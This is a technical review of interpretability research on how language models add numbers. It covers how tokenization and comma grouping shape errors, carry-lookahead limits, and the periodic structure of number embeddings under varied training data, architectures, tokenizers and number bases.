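In early 2024, Singh and Strouse found a way to change how a model's input is split into tokens without changing the model. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830 · 208 · 0. No token contains both a comma and a digit, so writing 8,302,080 makes the tokenizer group the digits from the right, as 8 · 302 · 080.

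The test had 90 random additions, ten for each combination of addend lengths from seven to nine digits. Each problem came after up to eight solved examples in the same format. The table gives accuracy with eight examples.

| Model | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

GPT-3.5 did about as well with spaces, periods, dollar signs or number signs in place of the commas. The gain therefore does not seem to come from familiarity with commas, though the models have probably seen many numbers written with them. The extra computation that added tokens give the model before it answers does not seem to explain the gain either. When Singh and Strouse added tokens with extra spaces, or with separators that kept the digits grouped from the left, accuracy did not recover.

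They then built a larger set of 1,300 problems to control the length of the answer. Without commas, GPT-3.5 missed 56 of the 900 problems whose answer was as long as the longer addend. When the answer was longer than both addends, it got 8.25% right. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows what is special about the fourth digit.

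| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First addend | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second addend | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, each group of the answer is the sum of the two groups above it. Without them, the first groups add up to 1182, and a carry from 208 + 945 = 1153 makes this 1183. The model can write only 118 in its first token, so the 3, which is the fourth digit, starts the next token, ahead of two digits that come from a different pair of groups. Singh and Strouse suspect that such misalignment causes the errors, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the seventh digit is displaced in the same way and the model got it wrong only some of the time.

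Misaligned addends caused far fewer errors. In two thirds of the 900 problems, the addends had different lengths, so their groups didn't line up, yet GPT-3.5 solved 94% of the whole set. It struggled when the answer's groups lined up with neither addend's. Such problems make up a little under a quarter of a random test like the first one, enough to account for most of the gap between 75.6% and 97.8%.

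GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the examples led it to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem came with commas. The weights are the same in both formats, so the model could add these numbers but didn't regroup the digits unless it wrote them out.

*IGC* (2025), which builds a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, describes a similar difficulty. Llama groups digits from the left, so finding the units digit requires knowing the number's length. A version of the calculator that aligned numbers from the right did much worse and often failed to learn at all.

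### Slips of one token in later models

Singh and Strouse found the same gap in two later versions of GPT-3.5. It was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they assume is a smaller model.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 problems for each length and asking for just the answer. It looked for two kinds of mistakes. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

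| Model | Digits per token | Errors of these two kinds | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | varies, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

Claude's and Gemini's tokenizers aren't public, so Bie and colleagues inferred them mainly from how the token count grows with the length of a number. In every model except GPT-5, the typical slip is by exactly one token. This is good evidence that the models align numbers by counting tokens, whatever a token contains.

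GPT-5's tokenizer also affected its accuracy, which was higher when the numbers' length was a multiple of three digits, so that every token was full. The model sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. The rate of misalignment errors also rose and fell every three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the single-digit models. The single-digit models still tended to make more misalignment errors overall, possibly because they had more tokens to line up.

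According to *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), commas still regroup the digits for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each digit as its own token with or without them. If commas help by regrouping digits, they should help Gemini little. Repeating the comma test on both kinds of model would test this prediction.

### Looking one digit ahead

People add from right to left, but a model writes its answer from left to right. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, it has to account for the carry from 7 + 5, which passes through the tens column into the hundreds. *The Lookahead Limitation* examines how far ahead models account for carries, using Mistral 7B and the first-generation Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, and Llama 3 8B.

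Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann trained linear probes to predict each digit of a three-digit sum from the hidden state just before the model starts its answer. In Gemma and Mistral, the probes recovered the first digit well and the second partly. For the last digit, accuracy stayed below 0.24 in every layer, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. In Llama 3, the probes recovered all three digits well, because the model has to output them together.

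If a model represented the sum on a helix with a circle of period 10, a linear probe could easily read the sum's last digit. The probe's failure suggests that Gemma and Mistral, unlike GPT-J, don't build a helix for the whole sum at this point, although they might still have one for each addend.

Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models follow a one-digit lookahead rule. To decide whether a carry will arrive, the model looks only at the digits in the next column. Let $t$ be their sum and $c_{\max}$ the largest carry that could enter that column, which is 1 when adding two numbers. The carry out of the column is then one of two values:

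$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{or} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

If they are equal, the carry is certain. If they differ, the rule picks one at random.

| | 147 + 293 = 440 | 147 + 255 = 402 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digits | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Tens digits ($t$) | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Possible carries | 1 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| First digit under the rule | 4 | 3 or 4, at random |

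The rule succeeds on the first sum but fails half the time on the second. When two numbers are added, the only uncertain case is a column whose digits add up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues tested this on sets of 100 problems. The table shows how often the first digit was right.

| Tens digits add up to | Rule | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| less than 9 (two sets) | 100% | 100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
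| more than 9 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 9, with a carry from the units | 50% | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| 9, without a carry | 50% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma make nearly all their mistakes where the rule predicts them, but only about half as many as it predicts. Always carrying, or never carrying, can't explain this shortfall, because it would reduce mistakes on one of the last two sets and increase them on the other. The models must use the units digits to some extent, even though the probes could barely recover the last digit of the sum.

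Baeumel and colleagues also used the rule to predict overall accuracy. Two digits can have 19 different sums, and only a sum of 9 leaves the first digit of the answer uncertain, so they predict that the first digit will be right 97.4% of the time. This treats the 19 sums as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so for random digits the prediction should be 95%. The same correction applies when there are more numbers to add. The next table shows accuracy on the first digit when the prompt contained one solved example.

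| Numbers added | Rule as published | Rule for random digits | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | about 90% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | about 85% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | about 80% | 70.8% | 83.9% |

The rule correctly predicts that accuracy falls as the number of addends grows, because larger carries make more column sums uncertain. But it is less exact than the published figures suggest. Gemma is more accurate than the corrected rule predicts in every row, while Mistral is more accurate than predicted in the first row and much less accurate in the last.

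Llama 3 made no mistakes on the uncertain three-digit sums, so Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers. For 111382 + 111634 = 223016, it has to write 223 before 016. The 3 depends on a carry from 382 + 634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and need a carry from the tens digits to reach 10. Llama's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply. *The Lookahead Limitation* concludes that models use the rule regardless of tokenization and size. The evidence for Llama is weaker than that conclusion implies, because there was no matching set of sums in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 and the tens digits produce no carry. A tendency not to carry would have caused the same drop.

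The digit that Llama gets wrong is the last one in its token. Singh and Strouse found the same in GPT-3.5, where almost all the errors not caused by longer answers were off by one in the last digit of an output token. Both models handle carries within a token well but have trouble with carries from a token they haven't written yet. In Gemma and Mistral every digit is its own token, so this kind of error can occur at any digit except the last one in the number.

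Baeumel and colleagues later explained why a model with single-digit tokens might look ahead only a little. Training rewards the model for information about later digits only if that information helps it get the current digit right. The short-lived tens circuit in Gemma 2 fits this explanation.

Some models may look more than one digit ahead. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry, each handling carries of a different length. They raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38% by intervening on the model as it ran.

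### A rule or a rough estimate

Wen and colleagues explain carry errors without a fixed lookahead. They propose that Qwen3-4B, another single-digit model, estimates how much the columns to the right add up to:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, it will make mistakes when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. For the first digit of 147 + 293, $\Phi$ is 1.40, which is safe. For 147 + 255 it is 1.02, so a small error could change the carry from 1 to 0.

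Qwen's errors on sums of three ten-digit numbers fit this pattern. They were most frequent near whole numbers and rarest halfway between them, and a noise level of about 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. Wen and colleagues also tried to correct the model's answers with two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry, which together gave 86.7% accuracy per digit. Using the true carry instead of the carry probe raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is the weaker step.

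A noisy estimate would also explain why Mistral and Gemma beat the one-digit rule on uncertain sums. When the tens digits add up to 9, a model with Qwen's noise level would get the first digit right about 68% of the time with a carry and about 76% without one. Mistral and Gemma scored between 71% and 86%. The comparison is rough because the noise level comes from a different model and a harder task, but these predictions are closer to the scores than the rule's 50%.

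The two explanations make different predictions for 161 + 241, which is also 402. Its tens digits add up to 10, so the one-digit rule determines the carry. But 61 + 41 and 47 + 55 are both 102, so a model that estimates size should be as likely to get 161 + 241 wrong as 147 + 255. Bie and colleagues' count of close carry errors doesn't show which explanation is right, because it combines columns that reach 10 on their own with columns that reach it through a carry.

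### Answers off by ten in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at GPT-J's mistakes on two-digit additions. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two causes of GPT-J's addition errors. The model might fail to carry when it builds the helix for the sum, or it might build the helix correctly and then convert it into the wrong answer. If it were failing to carry, answers that are 10 too low should occur mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. In a chi-squared test, such problems were no more common among these errors than among the others, so they rejected the first cause.

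GPT-J's final scores for possible answers most often have a dominant period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score high. The scores also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which would explain why answers 10 too low are more common than answers 10 too high.

The evidence that forgotten carries don't cause these errors is fairly good, though a test that finds no significant difference can't rule out a small one. The evidence that later layers misread the helix is weaker. If GPT-J placed the sum slightly wrong on the circle of period 100 but correctly on the circles with shorter periods, its answers would also be off by 10, even if later layers read the helix perfectly. Fitting a helix to the hidden states on problems that GPT-J gets wrong would show whether the sum is already in the wrong place before those layers read it.

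GPT-J's errors fit addition on circles better than column addition. The Clock method, which adds on circles, has no carry step, so GPT-J can get the last digit right and the tens digit wrong whether or not the sum involves a carry.

### Similar numbers, different procedures

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provide the most direct evidence that models can represent numbers similarly but add them differently. Levy and Geva's circular probes recover the digits of whole numbers about equally well from both models, yet Mistral gets about a quarter of the uncertain three-digit sums wrong and Llama 3 gets none wrong.

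The two models also differ in training, so this comparison alone can't show that the tokenizer is responsible. Comparisons within one model are better evidence because the weights stay the same and only the way numbers are split into tokens changes. GPT-3.5 improves when commas change how the digits are grouped, and Llama 3 has trouble with carries once the answer no longer fits in one token.

Different procedures might still use the same part of the helix. To estimate the carry in 47 + 55 as Wen and colleagues describe, a model needs the approximate size of the sum, which it could get from the helix's line or its circle of period 100. It could also get this from neurons that respond to ranges of numbers, as in a bag of heuristics, and the errors near 100 would be the same. Wrong answers can therefore show that a model relies on approximate size, but not whether it represents that size as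 a position on a helix.

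## Training experiments that change the text or the architecture

Fu and colleagues changed the training of their small models one thing at a time to find out what makes remainders readable. Probes on the baseline, a Transformer trained on unchanged educational web text, reached a kappa of 85.4% at period 10. The scores below are also for period 10 unless otherwise noted.

### Four changes to the training data

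Llama 3's tokenizer, which all these models use, turns the numbers in "The bridge is 120 meters long and opened in 1932" into the tokens 120, 193 and 2. Fu's team used four methods to change what a model could learn from such a sentence.

- **Resampling** replaces each number token with a random one, drawn according to how common each token is in the whole corpus. The bridge might now be 7 meters long and have opened in 150. Common numbers stay common, but they no longer have anything to do with the words or numbers around them.
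- **Swapping** fills the same places with a run of number tokens from other documents, in their original order. If the run is 15, 20, 25, the bridge is 15 meters long and opened in 2025.
- **Isolation** leaves the text alone but divides it into segments with a limited number of number tokens, and attention can't cross from one segment to another. The cuts fall halfway between number tokens, so most numbers keep some text on both sides.
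- **Shortening the context** cuts the text into windows of a fixed length. In a window of two tokens, the model can predict the second token only from the first.

| Training condition | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4% |
| Numbers resampled | chance |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% |
| One number token per segment | 45.0% |
| Two per segment | 53.0% |
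| Eight per segment | 77.2% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |

The Fourier spectra are nearly identical in all these models. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remain even with resampling, although it reduces the probes' accuracy to chance.

### Why uneven frequencies are enough for spikes

People use round numbers far more often than the numbers next to them. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. Rounding is one likely reason, since a speaker might call an audience of 103 "100 people" but would not call an audience of 100 "103 people".

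In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) found almost the same pattern in six European languages for numbers up to 99. They modeled the logarithm of a number's frequency as a steady decline with size, plus a bonus for divisibility. In English, the bonus was 1.13 for multiples of 10, 0.40 for multiples of 5, 0.13 for multiples of 3 and 0.12 for even numbers, while divisibility by 7 made no difference. They counted number words, but numerals have nearly the same frequency profile.

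We can predict the spikes from these bonuses alone. A bonus of $\beta$ for every multiple of $d$ is a sharp pattern, so it contains waves at all multiples of the frequency $1/d$, each of size $\beta/d$. The bonus for multiples of 10 therefore also contributes to the spikes at periods 5 and 2.

| Period | Size of the wave | Power compared with period 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.13/10 = 0.113 | 7 times |
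| 5 | 1.13/10 + 0.40/5 = 0.193 | 20 times |
| 2 | 1.13/10 + 0.12/2 = 0.173 | 16 times |
| 3 | 0.13/3 = 0.043 | 1 |

So the frequencies alone predict strong spikes at 2, 5 and 10 and only a weak one at 3. The calculation is approximate for Llama 3's tokens because they also occur as pieces of longer numbers. For example, the count for the token 199 includes every mention of a year in the 1990s.

A language model has to learn these frequencies to predict text well. In Fu's models, the embedding table also serves to score the possible next tokens: the score of the number $n$ is the product of the final hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ and the embedding $\mathbf{e}(n)$. In resampled text, the context can reveal that a number is coming but not which one. The best the model can do is to give each number its overall probability $p_n$. Unless it has a separate adjustable bias for each token, this requires

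$$\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{e}(n) = \log p_n + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all numbers. Taking the Fourier transform of both sides removes $c$ at every frequency except zero:

$$\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{F}_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \log p_n\, e^{-2\pi i\nu n}$$

If the right side is large at $\nu = 1/10$, $\mathbf{F}_{1/10}$ can't be close to zero. A model that has learned how common each number is will therefore have some of the same periodic structure in its embeddings, even if it has learned nothing else about numbers.

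Studies of other models have found frequency stored this way. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that BERT and GPT-2 encode word frequency along a direction in the output embeddings, and that a bias just before the output favors common words by using this direction. Many newer models lack such a bias, but *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) also describes a frequency direction in their output weights.

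The probes' failure on the resampled model follows almost directly from the experiment's design. If 37 and 48 are equally common, nothing in the resampled text distinguishes them, so no training method could teach a model that one ends in 7 and the other in 8. The spikes still appear, and that result is more informative than the probes' failure.

### Where separable remainders come from

In ordinary text, the context around a number carries information beyond the number's frequency. In English ordinals, for example, "st" follows 1, 21, 31 and 101, while "nd" follows 2, 22 and 32. A model can predict these endings more easily if its representations of numbers with the same last digit share a feature. Such cues may help explain why windows of two tokens are enough for a kappa of 40.6%, although the experiments don't show which words matter.

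Swapping removes cues of this kind, and the score falls to 28.8%. The remaining score must come from the order of the numbers, as in a numbered list or a series of dates. Swapping also corrupts some numbers. In the example, 20 and 25 were separate numbers in their original document but became the year 2025 in the new one. The 28.8% may therefore underestimate how much a model could learn from sequences of intact numbers.

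Isolation instead keeps the nearby words but separates the numbers. With one number token per segment, the score is 45.0%, lower than with windows of eight tokens. Shorter context can't be the only reason, because the segments average more than eight tokens as long as fewer than one token in eight is a number. Having other number tokens in the context must also help, and allowing eight per segment recovers most of the drop. Some of this benefit may come from tokens of the same number, since isolation also separates the 193 from the 2 in 1932.

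The isolated model also provides evidence that a good part of the separable structure doesn't depend on doing arithmetic. Its educational web text probably contains worked sums, but each segment has only one number token, so the 3, the 4 and the 7 in "3 + 4 = 7" can't influence one another. The model therefore never has an addition to learn from, yet probes for remainders score 45.0% at period 10 and 85.9% at period 2.

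This affects what it means to call the circles a data artifact. On their project page, Fu and colleagues describe the spikes as easy to get and the geometry as something a model has to learn. The spikes can be an artifact in the strict sense, since they appear in the number counts alone. Separable remainders also come from the data, but a model has to extract them from the way people use numbers. They are real knowledge about numbers, even if the model learned them from ordinals and lists and never uses them to add.

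The exact scores probably depend on how long the models trained. Probes of GPT-2, which has fewer than half as many parameters as these Transformers, scored 99.9% at period 10. In the unchanged model, Fourier power and probe accuracy rose smoothly throughout training, without the sudden jump that Nanda and colleagues saw in clock arithmetic. A model trained on swapped numbers might also score higher than 28.8% if it trained on more text. The scores are better evidence that each source of information helps than of how much a large model depends on it.

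### Circles from symmetry in the text

A mathematical theory of word vectors explains how co-occurrence can produce circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, compared with what their separate frequencies would predict:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

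Here $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency of the pair $(i, j)$. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose main directions of variation are the leading eigenvectors of this table.

For the months, the table has a simple symmetry. The association between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are, so January and March are about as closely associated as June and August. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place. The patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair completes one cycle per year, and plotting its sine against its cosine gives a circle of 12 months. Faster waves are also present but weaker. In Wikipedia, the association falls off roughly exponentially with distance, and the wave with $k$ cycles per year then has a power proportional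 to

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2k^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association fades. The predicted shapes match both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B.

The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all associations between months from the table, the vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information to recover the months' order. Similarly, the numbers in Fu's isolated model can still acquire common structure from the words around them, even though no number has another number in its context.

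The theory only partly covers numbers. Karkada's team mentions number lines as an example of a sequence with two ends but tests months, calendar dates, years and US states. For such a sequence, the theory predicts an open curve, again with the slowest waves strongest. For the numbers from 0 to 999, it would typically give a wave of period 10 about a hundredth of the power of a wave of period 100. That could explain the line and the slowest circle of the helix, which represent size, but not the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

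Numbers also violate the theory's main assumption, that no place in the sequence is special. Even years violate it slightly, because the two world wars put visible kinks in the curve. Round numbers are a much more regular exception. People probably mention 40 and 50 together far more often than chance would predict, but not 41 and 51, which are also ten apart. A theory of number embeddings would have to account for this difference.

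The theory also can't explain the spikes in the resampled model. $M$ divides out each word's own frequency, so resampling would make the rows for all numbers identical apart from noise, and the theory would give every number the same vector. Fu's Transformer had spikes in this case because it also had to predict how common each number is. In ordinary text, the spikes probably come both from how often people use each number and from how they use it. Fu's team also found clear spikes in vectors trained with PPMI, an older method that also largely divides out frequency, so how people use numbers must be periodic too.

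A circle that comes from co-occurrence may also go unused, as Feucht and colleagues found for the circle of months in Llama 3.1 8B.

Karkada's results for years also bear on single-digit tokenizers, because Gemma 2 2B's tokenizer splits 1776 into four tokens. The team gave the model prompts such as "In the year 1776" and took the hidden state at the last digit. Those hidden states lie along an open curve for the years from 1700 to 2020. The last digit alone couldn't produce this curve, so the model must have moved information from the earlier digits to that position. Years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also have similar hidden states. A circle of period 100 and a separate record of the last two digits would explain this similarity equally well. Years are unusually common in text, so the curve may not extend to a number like 4,371.

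### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues also changed the network and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, while keeping the text and tokenizer fixed. AdamW, the usual optimizer, scales the adjustment of each weight separately, while the newer Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Mamba-2, like Gated DeltaNet, does not use attention. The table gives kappa at period 10.

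| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

All three architectures learn separable remainders with either optimizer, and their spectra are nearly the same. But the Transformer ranks first with Muon and Mamba-2 ranks first with AdamW, so the results don't show that attention is especially good at learning this structure.

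According to deqing's model card for one of the isolated models, *convergent llama 300M muon isolate*, the Muon runs used Muon only for the weight matrices inside the network and AdamW for the embeddings. The optimizer therefore affected the embeddings indirectly, by changing what the layers that use them learned. Two companies could train the same architecture on the same text with the same tokenizer but with different optimizers, and get number embeddings of different quality.

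Two older methods, word2vec and PPMI, do much worse on the same text, scoring 29.3% and 27.1%. Both score lower than the Transformer trained on segments with only one number token each. These methods learn from which words occur near each other, so the Transformer must get additional structure from the text by predicting each token from everything before it.

Unlike the other networks, the LSTM had probes that scored at chance despite clear spikes. Reducing it from 12 layers to four didn't help, but adding residual connections raised its kappa from chance to 85% at period 2 and 39% at period 10. These connections add each layer's input to its output, as in a Transformer, so information and training signals can bypass the layer unchanged. The ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

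Reading text one token at a time with a running memory is therefore not what prevented the LSTM from learning remainders. A plausible explanation is that, without residual connections, too little information about the context reached the output, so the embeddings contained little information beyond frequency. The comparison with the Transformer isn't perfectly controlled, because the LSTM had only 232 million parameters and was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. But the gain from residual connections shows that neither difference fully explains the LSTM's failure.

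### Learning to add after pretraining

To test whether separable remainders are useful, Fu's team further trained the Transformer trained on unchanged text and the one trained on resampled numbers to do addition. They ran one experiment with numbers of up to six digits and another with up to nine. In both, the model with separable remainders improved much faster on 5,000 test problems.

The two models started with nearly identical spikes, so spikes alone don't give a model this head start. It is less clear whether separable remainders do, because the resampled model had never seen numbers used meaningfully. It couldn't have learned that 41 comes after 40, that 900 is larger than 90, or which digit groups belong to the same number, and any of these gaps could slow it down. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with pretrained embeddings in GPT-2 small also doesn't show whether separable remainders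 are responsible.

The models with intermediate scores could help show whether separable remainders cause the faster learning. If they do, the model with eight number tokens per segment should learn to add faster than the one with two, and that one faster than the model with swapped numbers. A more direct test would start from the model trained on unchanged text and remove the directions that separate the last digits, leaving size and everything else in place. If the model then learned to add as slowly as the resampled one, the remainders would be responsible for the difference.

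## Training experiments that change the tokenizer

Many features of ordinary text can lead a model to learn a number's last digit, so models trained on text can't show what a model would learn from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained Transformers from random weights on sums alone. Whether these models developed readable remainders depended on how many tokens each number took up.

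### Addition with one token per number or several

The models had the same design as the 300-million-parameter Transformer trained on web text. Each trained on 3 billion tokens and received feedback only on the tokens after the equals sign. Fu's team ran two tasks, each with both optimizers (Muon and AdamW) and two random seeds.

| | Several tokens per number | One token per number |
|---|---|---|
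| Numbers added | 1 to 9 digits | 0 to 999, with sums up to 999 |
| Distinct problems | practically unlimited | 500,500 |
| Fourier spectrum | same sharp spikes with both optimizers | varies with optimizer and seed |
| Linear probes for 2, 5 and 10 | near-perfect | near chance |
| Circular probe for the last digit | 84% correct | 11% correct |

The circular probe works much like Levy and Geva's, and its 84% result doesn't prove that the embeddings form a circle. If the embeddings had a separate direction for each of the ten possible last digits, a linear map could send those directions to ten points on a circle just as easily.

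The models that added longer numbers improved smoothly until they solved nearly all problems, both those in the training set and new ones. Single-token addition was much less predictable. With AdamW and one seed, the model learned its training problems first and began to solve new ones only after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. With the other seed, it never got all the training problems right and did no better than guessing on new ones. Training with Muon produced clear peaks in the spectrum, but at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10.

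The AdamW run that eventually solved new problems also lacked readable remainders in its embeddings, so a model can learn single-token addition without them. Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2 XL, trained from random weights, had likewise learned to add without any spikes.

### Why a three-digit token wraps around at 1,000

Take 123,789 + 456,512 = 580,301, with each number cut into two groups of three digits.

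| | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 123 | 789 |
| Second number | 456 | 512 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 580 | 1301 |
| Output | 580 | 301 |

The last groups add up to 1301, but the token has room for only three digits, so the model has to output 301 and carry the 1. In general, if $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are the groups in position $i$, counted from the right, then

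$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

The carry $\gamma_i$ is 0 or 1, and it is always 0 for the last group.

Dropping the 1,000 from 789 + 512 = 1,301 changes the remainder after division by 3, because 789 leaves 0 and 512 leaves 2, so their total leaves 2, but 301 leaves 1. The remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 don't change, because 1,000 is a multiple of all three. A model can therefore work out the last digit of the output without determining whether the total reaches 1,000. In this example, 9 + 2 = 11, so the output ends in 1. To use remainders after division by 3 or 7, the model would first have to determine whether the total reaches 1,000.

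Single-token addition never wraps around, because no sum in the task exceeds 999. Fu and colleagues point out that the same examples are correct whether we read them as addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. The task also doesn't favor a period of 10. The last digits of 123 and 456 give the last digit of 579, but remainders after division by 7 or 11 work just as well, and so does a circle with a period of 7.3. Models trained on this task may still add on circles, as Nanda and colleagues' network did, without those circles lining up with decimal digits. Muon's stray peaks would be consistent with this.

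Fu and colleagues argue that a task with answers modulo 1,000 should shape the embedding table, because the table also scores the possible answers. They argue that this raises the harmonic power at period 1,000 ($\Phi_{1000}$), and with it the power at every period that divides 1,000. But a high $\Phi_{1000}$ doesn't imply high power at those shorter periods. A table with a single wave of period 1,000 would have a high $\Phi_{1000}$ and no power at period 10. In a table of 1,000 numbers, the harmonics of period 1,000 include every frequency except zero, so a high $\Phi_{1000}$ only means that the embeddings differ from one another, which single-token addition also requires.

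The wrapping argument avoids this problem, but it doesn't single out 2, 5 and 10 either, since remainders by 4, 8, 25 and 125 also survive the loss of 1,000. The way Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits may explain the preference. The formula assumes that groups line up from the right, while this tokenizer, the default in Fu's experiments, groups from the left:

$$123 \cdot 456 \cdot 7 \;+\; 345 \cdot 678 \;=\; 158 \cdot 024 \cdot 5$$

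To output the final 5, the model has to add 7 and 678 and keep only the last digit. If all lengths from one to nine digits are equally common, two thirds of the pairs end in groups of different lengths. Unless Fu's team padded the numbers or changed the grouping, their models often had to extract the last digit from a three-digit token. This would make 10 matter much more directly than wrapping at 1,000 does. Training the same model with groups counted from the right would show how much of the effect remains.

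### The same sums with two tokenizers

The two tasks also differ in how often the model sees each problem, not just in the number of tokens. The single-token task has so few problems that the model saw each one about 1,000 times, so it could memorize them. A model that adds nine-digit numbers rarely sees the same sum twice. Repetition alone doesn't prevent a network from learning circles, since Nanda and colleagues' network learned circles after seeing its training problems thousands of times. But repetition could make the outcome depend more on chance.

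Fu and colleagues removed this difference by training models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One split numbers into groups of three digits, so a six-digit number took two tokens. The other gave most numbers their own token. Only the model with three-digit tokens developed the usual spikes and readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10.

This comparison is better, but the second tokenizer needs about a million number tokens instead of a thousand. A sum of two six-digit numbers with a six-digit answer contains six number tokens with the first tokenizer and three with the second, so each number token appears on average about 2,000 times less often with the second. With 1,024 values per embedding, as in Fu's other models, the embeddings for a million tokens would need about a billion parameters, three times as many as the entire original model.

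The second model may have seen each number too rarely to develop periodic embeddings. If it also failed to add, its spectrum can't show what kind of solution models tend to learn for single-token addition.

Single-token addition modulo 1,000 would be a cleaner test. The model would learn that 789 + 512 = 301, using the same 1,000 tokens as before, one per number. If wrapping is what matters, remainders for 2, 5 and 10 should become readable. If the models need multi-token numbers for another reason, such as uneven groups, accuracy on those remainders should stay at chance.

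### Number bases and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

Fu and colleagues also tested whether 2, 5 and 10 come from the decimal system. They trained models on sums of up to six digits in base 10, base 15 and base 16. In base 15, a column carries when it reaches 15.

| Base | Divisors of the base | Factors with no common divisor | Remainders that probes could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5, 10 | 2 × 5 | 2, 5, 10 |
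| 15 | 3, 5, 15 | 3 × 5 | 3, 5, 15 |
| 16 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none | none |

The periods depend on the base. In base 16, the spectrum had peaks at arbitrary frequencies and the probes scored at chance. So if a model trained only on sums learns periods of 2, 5 and 10, the reason isn't that they are good for arithmetic in general.

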